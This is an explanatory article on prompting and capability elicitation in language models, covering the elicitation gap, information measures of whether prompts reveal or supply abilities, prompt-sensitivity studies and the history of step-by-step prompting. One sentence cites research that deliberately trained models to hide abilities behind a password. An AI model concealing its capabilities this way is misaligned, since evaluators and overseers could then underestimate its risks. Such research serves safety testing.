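# How well the prompting of language models is understood by their developers and learned by their users

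## Prompts, capabilities and the claim that developers do not know the best prompt

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. The prompt is whatever a person gives the model for a task, whether a one-line question, a pasted contract or a page of instructions, and choosing it well is called prompting or prompt engineering. The same model can do a task well after one prompt and badly after another. When a model fails, its users therefore have to ask whether it lacks the ability or whether a different prompt would have worked, a question that seldom comes up with ordinary software. Some writers claim that even the companies that build the models do not know how to get the best from them.

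### From predicting text to answering questions

Developers build a model in stages, and the first and largest is text prediction. They break an enormous collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the program predict each token from the ones before it. After each round of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the tokens that came next in the text slightly more probable. A model at this stage continues documents. It has no special tendency to answer questions, because the text after a question in the training data may be an answer, another question or a joke.

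Early users got useful work out of such models by writing the beginning of a document that would naturally continue with what they wanted. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who experimented at length with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, gives an example from its predecessor, GPT-2. A user who added "TL;DR:" to the end of an article got a summary, because a summary tends to follow those letters on the internet. Gwern remarks that few people would have thought of doing this.

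Later training turns this text-continuer into an assistant. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller set of examples, typically conversations with the kind of reply they want. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The assistant still produces its reply token by token, usually with some randomness in the choice of each token. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Ask the AI*, a survey of prompting for ordinary users, that the same prompt can produce different responses on different attempts, and that a slight rewording can change them again.

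The user's message is only part of what reaches the model. A company that builds a product on a model usually places a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the user's messages. The model also runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. For example, a coding assistant's harness lets the model run a program, read the error message and try again. Many models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks before and while it answers. Higher effort generally improves results but costs more, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The guide adds that two hosting companies may serve the same model with materially different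 capabilities. A test score therefore depends on all of these factors, and a low score may have little to do with the wording of the prompt.

### Observed performance, capability and the gap between them

Observed performance is the score that a model gets in one particular test, with one prompt, one harness and one group of settings. Capability is what the model can do under the best input and set-up within a stated budget. Elicitation is the work of getting from the former towards the latter: rewording the prompt, adding tools, sampling several answers and choosing among them, or giving the model some light further training. The elicitation gap is the distance that remains:

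**Elicitation gap = max P(x, s) − P(x₀, s₀)**

Here P is the model's average score on a fixed task, x is the prompt and other input, and s is the set-up, including the harness, the reasoning effort and the number of attempts. The maximum is over every combination of x and s within the budget B. The tester used x₀ and s₀.

The definition needs a budget, because with enough attempts even random guessing looks like capability. A program that guesses at random on a four-option quiz gets 25% right with one attempt per question, but about 94% if it has ten attempts and any correct one counts. The right budget also depends on who is using the model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes that evaluators might not match the resources and expertise of a state, so an intelligence service could still get better performance from a model after a testing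 team believes it has reached the maximum. Some tests don't aim for the maximum. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses "capability elicitation" to mean raising performance to the level the test's purpose requires, which for a customer-service product may be the level seen in typical use.

Suppose a tester gives a model 200 questions. The model answers 40% correctly with prompt A and 65% with prompt B, with everything else the same. The 40% score is a fair forecast for anyone who will use prompt A, but it is only a lower bound on the model's capability. The 65% score raises that bound and shows that a tester who stopped at prompt A would have underestimated the model's capability by at least 25 points. The best prompt within the budget could score anywhere from 65% to 100%, which is 25 to 60 points above prompt A and 0 to 35 points above prompt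 B. A tester who concludes from the 65% score that prompt B is the best prompt would repeat the mistake of treating the highest score so far as the model's capability.

Even treating 65% as a lower bound on the model's ability requires some care. With 20 questions instead of 200, the same percentages would mean 8 right answers against 13, a difference that could well be due to luck. Prompt B may also contain hints, which would supply part of the ability rather than just reveal it. And if the tester tried fifty wordings and reported the best one's score on the same questions used to choose it, some of the 25-point gain comes from how well that wording happens to suit those questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and tells testers to keep a separate set of questions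 for the final score.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

A single success with any prompt and set-up within the budget proves that a model can do a task. Proving that it cannot would require showing that every such prompt and set-up fails, and no tester has tried more than a tiny share of them. Gwern wrote of GPT-3 that "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence", where sampling means having the model generate text. A commenter repeated the sentence in the MetaFilter discussion *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* in July 2020, within weeks of the model's release. An early blog post on the same model, *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*, also concludes that a failure proves only that the prompt did not work and leaves open whether the model can do the task.

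Gwern compares testing a language model to giving a child an intelligence test. A frightened or bored child can easily score far below their ability, while hardly anyone gets a top score by accident, so a psychologist who reports the score without asking about the child's state commits malpractice. One of Gwern's examples is the Word in Context benchmark, on which GPT-3 scored below chance in OpenAI's own paper. Outsiders raised the same model's score above 70% with better prompts.

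A second example from Gwern is weaker evidence than it looks. The critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis had collected questions that GPT-3 got wrong, but they had tested it through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game running on a fine-tuned version of the model. When Douglas Summers-Stay gave the failed questions to GPT-3 itself, it answered half of them correctly. This shows how much a harness and extra fine-tuning can hide a model's abilities. But Marcus and Davis had picked the failures out of a larger batch, and because the model's answers vary from run to run, it would have answered some of them correctly on a second try in any set-up.

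*GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* examines the quality of writing, which can't be scored by counting right answers. Its author asked for the opening of a story under the same invented title and byline each time, and varied only the line above them, from an announcement of an award-winning story to a casual "plz enjoy" and a bare fragment. Across five stories per line, quality roughly followed the order the author had predicted, and the weaker stories had more spelling mistakes. The author judged the stories knowing which line had produced each one, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement.

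*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) measures a model's grammatical knowledge both directly from the probabilities it gives to text and from its answers to prompts about grammar. The difference, which the paper calls the "inarticulate gap", is knowledge that the chat interface fails to bring out. For Google's Gemma 3 models before chat training, in the languages with the most training text, the gap fell from 0.473 in the smallest model (1 billion parameters) to 0.070 in the 27-billion-parameter model. Much of the smallest model's apparent lack of grammatical knowledge was difficulty with the format of the question.

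Failures are still evidence. A hundred failures under varied and sensible prompts should lower confidence that the ability is there, though not to zero. Gwern did not explain away every failure. On the parity task, which asks whether a string of digits contains an even or odd number of ones, GPT-3's probabilities for the two answers stayed at almost exactly 50:50 however many examples the prompt contained. That looks much more like a real limit than one bad answer does. A success can come from a lucky guess or a memorised solution, so it is the strongest evidence where luck is least likely, as with a long program that runs.

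With current models, it is still hard to tell whether a poor result comes from the prompt or the model. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941 into an engaging website. He found the first version accurate but joyless, and the second a childish game with bells to ring. The model fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it had noticed none of them unprompted. Mollick could not say whether this was a difference in taste, a failure to specify what he wanted or a weakness of the model. The quick fixes show that the model could produce the better pages, but nobody tested whether a different opening prompt would have produced them without a critic's feedback.

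### Three versions of the claim

The claim that developers do not know the best prompt can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning is not evidence for the others.

The weak version of the claim is that developers cannot name the best prompt for a task before trying some candidates. Hardly anyone disputes this. Mollick's *A guide to prompting AI (for what it is worth)*, written for users of GPT-4, warns that it can be hard to know in advance which approaches will work, and the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls elicitation "part science, part craft". The weak version may also be harmless. If a hundred sensible prompts all score within a point of one another, not knowing the best one beforehand makes little difference.

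The middle version of the claim is that developers cannot bound how much better the best prompt would be. This version matters much more for safety testing. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that yields an upper bound on the score that models will reach on some measure of risk once in use. As the example with 40% and 65% shows, a raw score gives only a lower bound. An upper bound also requires an argument that the untried prompts would not do much better, and under the middle version developers have no sufficient argument of that kind. This could be true even if the best prompt is no better than the one developers already have.

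The strong version of the claim is that large gains are already available and nobody has found them. *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, makes this claim explicitly. It argues that most of the capabilities GPT-3 is now known to have were unknown when it came out. It adds that companies have since focused on building the next model instead of studying the present one, so today's best models should have a great deal of untapped capability.

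Several replies to the post disagree. One commenter guessed that the gap had stayed stable or shrunk since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning now elicits much of what models can do. The same commenter proposed a rough bound, which assumes that models could do as well on messier work, with proper elicitation, as they do on the kinds of task that developers train them on. Another replied that a rough bound is not enough for high assurance, since the worry is about what nobody has thought of. A third asked whether the best models of six, twelve or eighteen months earlier could match current ones with maximum elicitation, which is a fair test of the strong version of the claim. The post's author offered no such comparison, and based the case on the history of GPT-3, experience with open-source models and the expectation that people will know much better what to do with a model three years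 after its release.

Mollick and the software engineer Sean Goedecke have both said that the laboratories do not know what their models can do, which is a slightly different claim from any of these versions. In *I don't care about your magic prompts*, Goedecke writes that nobody knows what language models are capable of, including the companies that train them, and that everybody is still discovering new abilities in existing models. His example is OpenAI's o3, which people had just found could work out where photographs were taken better than human experts. He infers from the public's surprise that OpenAI was surprised too, but gives no evidence about what the company knew. In the same post he is dismissive of collections of perfect prompts. He grants that small changes of wording can have surprising effects, but he spends far more time on giving the model the relevant context. He is describing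 ignorance about which tasks are worth trying, whereas the elicitation gap concerns how much better a model could do at a given task.

Mollick has made the point repeatedly. *ChatGPT does not have a user manual. Let’s not create one*, by Warr, Oster and Mishra, quotes an interview in which he says of the developers, "They don't even know what the capabilities of these systems are." In *Latent Expertise*, he gives one reason, which is that it is not always clear what models learn from their training data. That would hold inside a laboratory as well as outside. *‘Nobody knows anything’ and ‘this time is different’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in May 2026 he told an audience of corporate leaders that he talks to AI laboratories and chief executives all the time and "nobody knows anything". He was discussing how businesses should use AI, so the remark is hard to read as a claim about prompts.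 In his guide to prompting, Mollick says flatly that there are no secret prompts.

He comes closest to the strong version in *The Overhang* (2026), where he writes that the capabilities of existing models are barely being used and often not well understood. He had not known that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could operate Blender, a complicated 3D modelling program, until it did so while making a trailer for his book. But he defines the "capability overhang" as the gap between what models can do and what almost anyone is doing with them, and most of that gap could be methods that specialists already know but others have not picked up. In that case, the gap would not be evidence that developers lack this knowledge. The newsletter Mimsical's *AI Is an Assistant, Not a Replacement* conflates undiscovered abilities with unused ones, placing a headline about "undiscovered abilities" over a passage on what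 most people have yet to try.

The newsletter's main example is a real discovery, though. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, found a way to get finished programs out of it without human intervention. This shows that the strong version of the claim was true of the model before the discovery, at least for that kind of work. It doesn't show whether another gain of the same size remains to be found.

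## When a prompt reveals an ability and when it supplies one

When a new prompt raises a model's score, the gain may come from an ability the model already had or from something in the prompt. Only the first counts as an undiscovered ability. Without a way to tell the two apart, the claim that developers do not know what their models can do becomes trivial, because almost any model can pass a test if the prompt contains the answers.

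### Four prompts that raise a score

Suppose a model fails a test of 200 questions with four options each. Adding the answer key to the prompt would raise its score to 100%. Picking one of four equally likely options takes 2 bits of information, where a bit is the information in one fair coin toss. The key therefore contains 400 bits, which is all the information needed to answer the test. The model contributes only the ability to look up answers in a list, and it will do no better than before on questions the key doesn't cover.

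A textbook chapter in the prompt is harder to classify. If the questions are about the grammar of a language the model has hardly seen, the chapter supplies the rules, and the model supplies the ability to read them and apply them to new sentences. A good result shows that the model can use a grammar it is given, which is a real ability but a different one from having already learned the grammar. A tester can measure how much the chapter contributes by shortening it. If the title alone produces most of the gain, the model had already learned the rules and only needed a cue to use them.

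The instruction "check your work" is the same for every question, so it can't contain the answer to any of them. Any improvement has to come from the model, helped by the extra computation it uses to check. But a person who types the instruction only after wrong answers is also telling the model which answers were wrong, and if a question has only two options, this gives the model the right one.

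Even a meaningless string can supply information if someone found it by searching through many strings. A tester who tries 1,000 random strings on one four-option question will very probably find some that produce the right answer by luck. The choice of one string out of 1,000 can carry about 10 bits of information, enough for the answers to five such questions. If the same string also works on 200 new questions, luck and selection can't explain it, so the ability must be in the model. Researchers deliberately trained models like this for *The Elicitation Game*, with hidden abilities that appear only after a password.

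In all four cases, whether the prompt reveals an ability or supplies one depends on how much information the prompt contains compared with how much the task requires. The length of the shortest input that would have worked is a better measure of this than the length of the actual prompt. A long prompt may be mostly padding, while the two words "Euclid's algorithm" can call up a method that takes a page to write out.

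### The shortest program that reaches a score

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) makes that measure exact. It defines the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that reaches a chosen score on the task using the model. The program may contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of changes to the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. All of these have a length in bits, so prompting and fine-tuning can be compared on the same scale. The program has to work on new questions from the same source, so storing the answers to old questions doesn't help.

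The experiments used three open models that had been trained to predict text but not to chat. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the models initially scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3, to 72.2%. That is too little information to teach arithmetic, so nearly all of the skill must already have been in the model. The shortest useful programs were mostly prompts, which brought modest gains. Higher scores required training examples or changes to the parameters.

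No general procedure can compute the length of the shortest program, so every figure of this kind is an upper bound. Failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists, just as a failed prompt doesn't prove that the model lacks an ability.

Another way to show that a prompt supplied no answers is to have the model write them. The 2026 post *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* describes prompts with worked examples whose labels came from the model's own earlier predictions, filtered for logical consistency. These prompts achieved 83–100% of the gain from examples with the true labels, so most of the benefit of the true labels can't have come from the facts in them. However, models trained on about 30,000 examples instead of about 2,000 did better with the true labels, as one would expect if models begin to learn something new from large amounts of data.

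### Excess description length

Program length shows how little information is enough to reach a score. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a related measure, how much useful information a model takes in while it learns from a particular set of examples. The paper calls an improvement "elicitation" when training brings out an ability the model already had, and "teaching" when training adds the ability. A test score taken before training can't distinguish the two.

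The measure treats prediction as compression. If a model gives the correct label a probability of 1/2, a good code can transmit that label in 1 bit. At a probability of 1/8, it takes 3 bits. In general, a label with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so the number of bits rises as p falls and is close to 0 when p is close to 1.

Suppose a sender and a receiver have identical copies of the model. Both have the questions, but only the sender has the labels. The sender encodes the first label using the model's current predictions and transmits it. Both then train their copies on that example in the same way, and the sender uses the updated model to encode the second label. They repeat this until the receiver has all the labels and the same trained model as the sender, even though no parameters were sent. The total number of bits sent is the number needed to transmit the labels while the model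 learns from them.

Some of that cost would remain however well the model had learned, because some labels are unpredictable. To estimate this part, Donoway and colleagues measure the trained model's average cost per label on new examples and multiply it by the number of training examples. Excess description length, or EDL, is the difference:

**EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L(θ\*)**

Here ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) is the model's loss, in bits, on label yᵢ for question xᵢ just before it trained on that example. The sum runs over all n examples, and L(θ\*) is the final model's average loss on new examples. If training makes several passes through the data, the sum includes only the first.

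Suppose a model has to translate English words into one of eight languages it can already translate into, but it hasn't been told which one. It gives each language's word a probability of 1/8. The first label takes 3 bits to encode and identifies the language, so later labels take none. EDL is 3 bits whether there are 10 examples or 500. In a second task, an invented code randomly assigns one of eight made-up words to each of 100 English words. The model again starts at 1/8, but each pairing is a separate fact that takes 3 bits to encode the first time it appears.

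A random draw of 100 training examples from the code, with repeats allowed, covers about 63 of the 100 words, and encoding the labels takes about 190 bits. The model hasn't learned the other 37 words, so encoding the answer to a new question takes 1.1 bits on average, or 110 bits for a hundred questions. EDL is the difference, about 80 bits.

| Training examples | EDL, known languages | Per example | EDL, invented code | Per example |
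|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 bits | 0.30 | 1.6 bits | 0.16 |
| 100 | 3 bits | 0.03 | 80 bits | 0.80 |
| 200 | 3 bits | 0.015 | 179 bits | 0.90 |
| 500 | 3 bits | 0.006 | 288 bits | 0.58 |

The model starts both tasks with the same score and, given enough examples, reaches a perfect score on both, so the tasks differ only in what happens in between. For the known languages, EDL per example falls from the start. For the invented code, it rises while the facts accumulate, peaks, and then falls as new examples repeat old ones. Donoway and colleagues predict the same patterns for real models. Elicitation should produce a steadily falling EDL per example and a small total EDL relative to the improvement, while teaching should produce an initial rise and a large total.

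The two tasks are versions of toy models in the paper, which has three others. In one, the labels are random. The model may memorise them, but that doesn't help it predict new ones, so EDL is zero on average. In another, a rule that saves 3 bits on 1% of questions improves the average by only 0.03 bits, so an important ability that few questions call for may barely change the average. The last separates the format of an answer from its content. A model that has to learn to write "The answer is" before each number will pick up the phrase quickly, and this early learning can look like elicitation of mathematical ability, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

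They also argue that a single yes-or-no label can give a model much more than one bit of information about which rule applies. This is true when the label is an improbable one. If only one of eight equally likely rules gives "yes", then seeing "yes" identifies the rule and provides 3 bits. Seeing "no" provides only 0.19 bits, and the average is 0.54 bits. On average, a yes-or-no label can't provide more than one bit.

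A deeper problem is that EDL measures how many bits it takes to reach an ability, which can differ from how much of the ability the model already had. An instruction to call every cat a "blorp" is new to the model but takes very few bits to teach. A password of 40 random characters contains about 260 bits, but the ability it unlocks may already be entirely in the model. The line between revealing and supplying an ability is clear in extreme cases, such as when a few bits unlock a skill that would take millions of bits to write down, but it is somewhat arbitrary in between.

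### How few parameters are enough

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 paper also led by Donoway, limits the information that training can add by limiting how many parameters it may change. The researchers picked a few parameters at random, trained only those and compared the result with training the whole model. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the original model and the fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. For a model that scores 40% before fine-tuning and 80% after full fine-tuning, those figures would mean scores of up to 60% and of 78%. An S-shaped (logistic) curve fitted the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered across task formats, subjects and model families, including reasoning models.

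*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) helps convert those parameter counts to bits. In its experiments, full fine-tuning stored up to 3.95 bits per parameter. If scattered parameters each hold about as much, 100 of them could store about 400 bits, the size of the answer key to the 200-question test, and 10,000 could store about 5 kilobytes. That is enough to store a format, a style or a pointer to the right method, but far too little to store the knowledge of a whole subject.

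In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train just 13 parameters (26 bytes) of a Qwen2.5 model with 7.6 billion, raising its score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83% with the same 13 parameters. They argue that worked solutions make a model absorb every detail of the text, relevant or not, while a reward only marks which attempts succeeded. They suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only the style had to change, perhaps towards longer answers.

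Some of the 15-point gain may come from the test set-up. In a second series of experiments with a different prompt template, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before any training and 91.8% after training with 13 parameters. The harder tests give better evidence. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, the score rose from 30% to 54.5%, and the average over six tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for full training. But all of these tests are in mathematics, and Llama models responded much less than Qwen models. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in its original training, in which case the hidden "ability" could be partly memory.

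A low parameter count alone doesn't prove that a model already had an ability, so the most useful experiments change what the model knows beforehand. Donoway and colleagues report that when they first taught a model multiplication in ordinary notation, a task that had looked like teaching then looked like elicitation, and the information it needed fell by a factor of 10 to 100. When they shuffled the labels at random, EDL fell to nearly zero. *Bits That Count* gives the full results for arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to elicit a large part of a model's best performance, while teaching a missing ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more bits.

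The phrase "it was already there" can still apply too broadly. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* considers networks whose internal parameters are still random and trains only the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back. It argues that if this works, the untrained network already implements the task, up to a choice of encoding. By that standard, a network that has never seen any text could have abilities. But the best GSM8K score that Vergara-Browne and colleagues could get from a randomly initialised Olmo3 with 7 billion parameters was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% after training on text prediction, so in that case the ability came from the training text.

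### What ordinary text cannot make a model do

The experiments with parameters show what small changes inside a model can achieve, but a user can usually change only the text. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies what prompts made of ordinary tokens can do when the model's parameters stay fixed.

The simplest limit on what prompts can do comes from counting. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts but 10¹⁰⁰ possible twenty-token answers. A given prompt can make at most one answer to a question more likely than not, so for any model, nearly all twenty-token answers are out of reach of every ten-token prompt. Most of these answers are gibberish, and the proof doesn't identify a useful one that is out of reach. But the argument explains why a prompt that makes a model print an arbitrary password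 generally has to contain about as much information as the password.

A stronger theorem allows longer prompts. Yu and colleagues prove that for some sets of questions, no transformer (the type of network behind most language models) can be steered to every possible set of answers. The proof uses two questions whose outputs grow more alike as the prompt gets longer, because the question makes up an ever smaller share of the input. The result depends on several assumptions:

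- The parameters are fixed, and one prompt has to serve all the questions.
- The answers may be arbitrarily long, while the prompt's length may grow only as a fixed power of theirs.
- The model has to give each complete answer at least a certain probability.

Yu and colleagues show that the impossibility disappears for a large class of question sets if the answers have a maximum length. Someone who knew the questions in advance could then build a transformer that a prompt can steer to any answers within that limit. Earlier proofs that prompting is Turing-complete, meaning that the right prompt can make a model carry out any computation, also concern a purpose-built transformer. Neither kind of result shows that the same is true of a model trained on internet text.

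Two further theorems concern prompt length. When a prompt is much shorter than the answer, it barely changes the model's average loss per token. When it is much longer, the model tends to give the same answer to all questions that have the same length and last token. A short prompt can still change the reply completely without changing the average loss much, because the loss at each token assumes that the model can already see the correct answer up to that point. "Reply in French", for example, mainly affects the loss on the first few words, since a text that begins in French will probably continue in French anyway. Small average improvements also add up over a long answer. An improvement of 0.01 per token (in natural-log units) over 1,000 tokens makes the exact answer about 22,000 times as likely.

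Yu and colleagues also prove that finding the best prompt of limited length is NP-hard, so no method can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their last result is about whether a prompt that works on a set of test questions will work on new ones. For a guarantee that covers every possible prompt, the number of questions has to grow in proportion to the prompt's length. With their formula, a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000, it takes about 100,000 questions to be 95% sure that the prompt's scores on the test questions and on new ones differ by at most ten points. For a single prompt chosen before anyone looks at the questions, standard statistics gives the same assurance with about 185. The extra questions are needed when someone uses the test questions to search for a prompt, as when they find a meaningless string by trial and error.

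### From the experiments to deployed models

The counting argument applies to any deployed model with a fixed set-up, since it requires no assumption about what happens between prompt and answer. The theorem about long prompts is much less informative in practice, because the length at which the prompt drowns out the question depends on the model and may be far beyond what the model can accept. Yu and colleagues support their main results with only small proof-of-concept experiments.

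The parameter counts need a different adjustment, because the 50% and 95% in the 2025 experiments are shares of the gap between a model that has only learned text prediction and a fully fine-tuned one. The developers of a chat model have already closed much of that gap. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured this in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3. Before later training, the model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score. Afterwards, anything beyond 10,000 bits made little difference. The later training had included practice problems for that test, which may explain part of the change. On tasks that developers train on heavily, chat models therefore probably have less hidden performance than the figures for models without later training suggest. The experiments don't show how much is left on tasks that developers neglect.

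How the numbers change with scale is also uncertain. Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get within 95% of their full performance, and they expect that models with trillions of parameters will need only a handful for many tasks. But their trend comes from much smaller models, and the experiments Donoway and colleagues describe stop at 14 billion parameters. EDL also has no version yet for reinforcement learning, which is now a large part of training reasoning models.

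A developer could calculate EDL for its own models because it has their parameters and probabilities. Most users of a commercial model have neither, but they can still test whether a prompt reveals an ability or supplies it by removing the facts and keeping the instructions, or by trying the prompt on new questions. If the model has a search tool, they also have to check what it retrieved, because a three-word prompt can lead the model to a textbook chapter that was in neither the prompt nor the model's parameters.

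## Why the best prompt cannot be worked out in advance

The argument that developers do not know how to get the best from their models starts from the premises that nobody can deduce the best input from a model's design and that people, often outsiders, have found ways to get much better results from models after their release.

### Learned behaviour and the number of possible prompts

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules that turn an input into an output, so someone who reads the code can usually predict what an input will do. The developers of a language model write a training procedure and choose the training text, and the procedure sets billions of parameters. No line of code specifies how the model should respond to a colon or the word "please". Developers can run a prompt to see what the model does with it, but the result tells them little about prompts they haven't run.

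There are too many possible prompts to test them all. A machine that had tried a billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have covered about one in 10²³ of the 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts. Even a very large experiment covers a negligible share of the possibilities. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) tested hundreds of thousands of prompt variations on 120 tasks and five chat models, in 3.24 million combinations of prompt and example.

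The huge number of possible prompts does not by itself make a very good one hard to find. Someone who draws 300 prompts at random from a pool of any size has a 95% chance of including at least one from the best 1% of that pool. With accurate scoring, a few hundred trials will therefore usually find a very good prompt of the kind that people think of writing. The method fails if the best prompts are rare and far better than the rest of the top 1%, or if they are of a kind that nobody puts in the pool.

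Another way to search is to start with a reasonable prompt, change one thing at a time and keep whatever helps. That works only if similar prompts tend to get similar scores.

### How much formatting changed accuracy in 2023

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of formatting choices that leave a prompt's meaning unchanged in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They took 53 tasks in which the model chooses an answer from a fixed set, and wrote a grammar of plausible formats that differed in separators, spaces, capital letters and the numbering of options. For each task they sampled ten formats, keeping the same worked examples in the same order. They call the difference in accuracy between the best and worst format the "spread".

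The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and several tasks had spreads of more than 70. In one task, the model had to sort short passages into four types of stereotype. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the colons must have pushed the model towards particular wrong answers. With 320 formats per task, the largest spread was 87.6 points for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and 56 points for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, whose median spread was 6.4.

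Sclar and colleagues also tested whether small changes lead gradually towards the best format. They sampled sequences of three formats, each one small change away from the last, and counted how often accuracy rose or fell steadily along the sequence. It did so in 32.4% of the sequences for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for other tasks, about the 33.3% expected if the three scores were in random order. Someone improving a format one change at a time would therefore have had no consistent trend to guide them.

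Good formats didn't carry over reliably between models either. When one of the two larger LLaMA-2 models beat the other by at least two points with one format, a different format reversed the result by at least two points 14% of the time. The AI Security Institute likewise reports that elicitation methods in general transfer poorly across models and tasks.

These numbers are larger than what a typical user would have lost, because the spread runs from the worst format to the best and most formats lie in between. But ten formats are a small sample, and Sclar and colleagues estimated that testing twenty would widen the spread by at least five points on about 17% of tasks.

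### Sensitivity to wording in 2025 and 2026

Small models are still sensitive to wording. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reworded the questions in ARC, a multiple-choice science test, and gave them to two open models of about 7 billion parameters. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points. Because it fell in every comparison, some of the drop may have come from rewording that made the questions less clear, or from the models having seen the original questions in training.

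The best commercial models were much steadier in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026), which tested models on clinical cases with several wordings of the same prompt. It measured agreement between the answers with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance. In the more complex of two settings, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.964 and OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 0.947, while the decisions of weaker open models could change substantially with the wording. A model can give the same wrong answer every time, so kappa doesn't measure accuracy. *KairosAgent* (2026), which describes an agent for forecasting time series, reports that rewording the agent's instructions for using its tools changed accuracy by +0.17, −1.95 and +1.71 points in three subject areas.

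Where wording does matter, its effects remain hard to predict. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied prompts that tell a model to act as a judge and score other text. It classified 50 of these prompts by features such as length, choice of verb and whether the prompt assigns the model a role, but no feature predicted better than chance how closely different models agreed in their scores. The test could easily have missed a modest effect, because it compared only five paraphrases at a time, and with so few, even grouping them at random accounts for 26–48% of the variation.

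All of these experiments reword a request without changing its substance. A model that gives the same answer to every paraphrase may still do far better with a prompt that changes how it approaches the task, and the best-known discovery in prompting was a prompt of this kind.

### The discovery of step-by-step prompting

When GPT-3 came out in 2020, it failed at most simple arithmetic problems, such as multiplication. Early users, some of them playing AI Dungeon, found a remedy that July, according to Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue*. They set up a fictional dialogue in which a character solved the problem step by step, and GPT-3 could then solve problems it otherwise got wrong. Gwern writes that nobody had predicted this and that several groups later rediscovered it.

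An early LessWrong post, *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*, describes getting GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by dividing the work between two AI Dungeon sessions. One picked out the next number and the other kept the running total. Its author almost quit several times while looking for prompts that worked, and a reader who tried the opening question got a muddled answer. Another reader warned that the most impressive demonstrations would tend to be those where the human's share of the work was hardest to see, but thought this was only a small problem here. *How We Accidentally Gave our Bots Their Personalities*, a post from AI Dungeon's makers, describes a simpler method. Each example in the prompt contains an input, a reason and an output, so GPT-3 writes a reason before its own output.

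In January 2022, Google researchers published the idea as "chain-of-thought prompting" in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). They put eight questions with worked solutions in the prompt. In May, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that a model could reason step by step without the examples. The researchers began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step", let it continue, and used a second prompt to extract the final answer.

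| Experiment | Model | Test | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | PaLM, 540 billion parameters | GSM8K | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| Wei and colleagues | GPT-3, 175 billion | GSM8K | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| Wei and colleagues | GPT-3, 6.7 billion | GSM8K | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Kojima and colleagues | GPT-3, 175 billion | GSM8K | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Kojima and colleagues | GPT-3, 175 billion | MultiArith | 17.7% | 78.7% |
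| Kojima and colleagues | GPT-3, 175 billion | CommonsenseQA | 68.8% | 64.6% |

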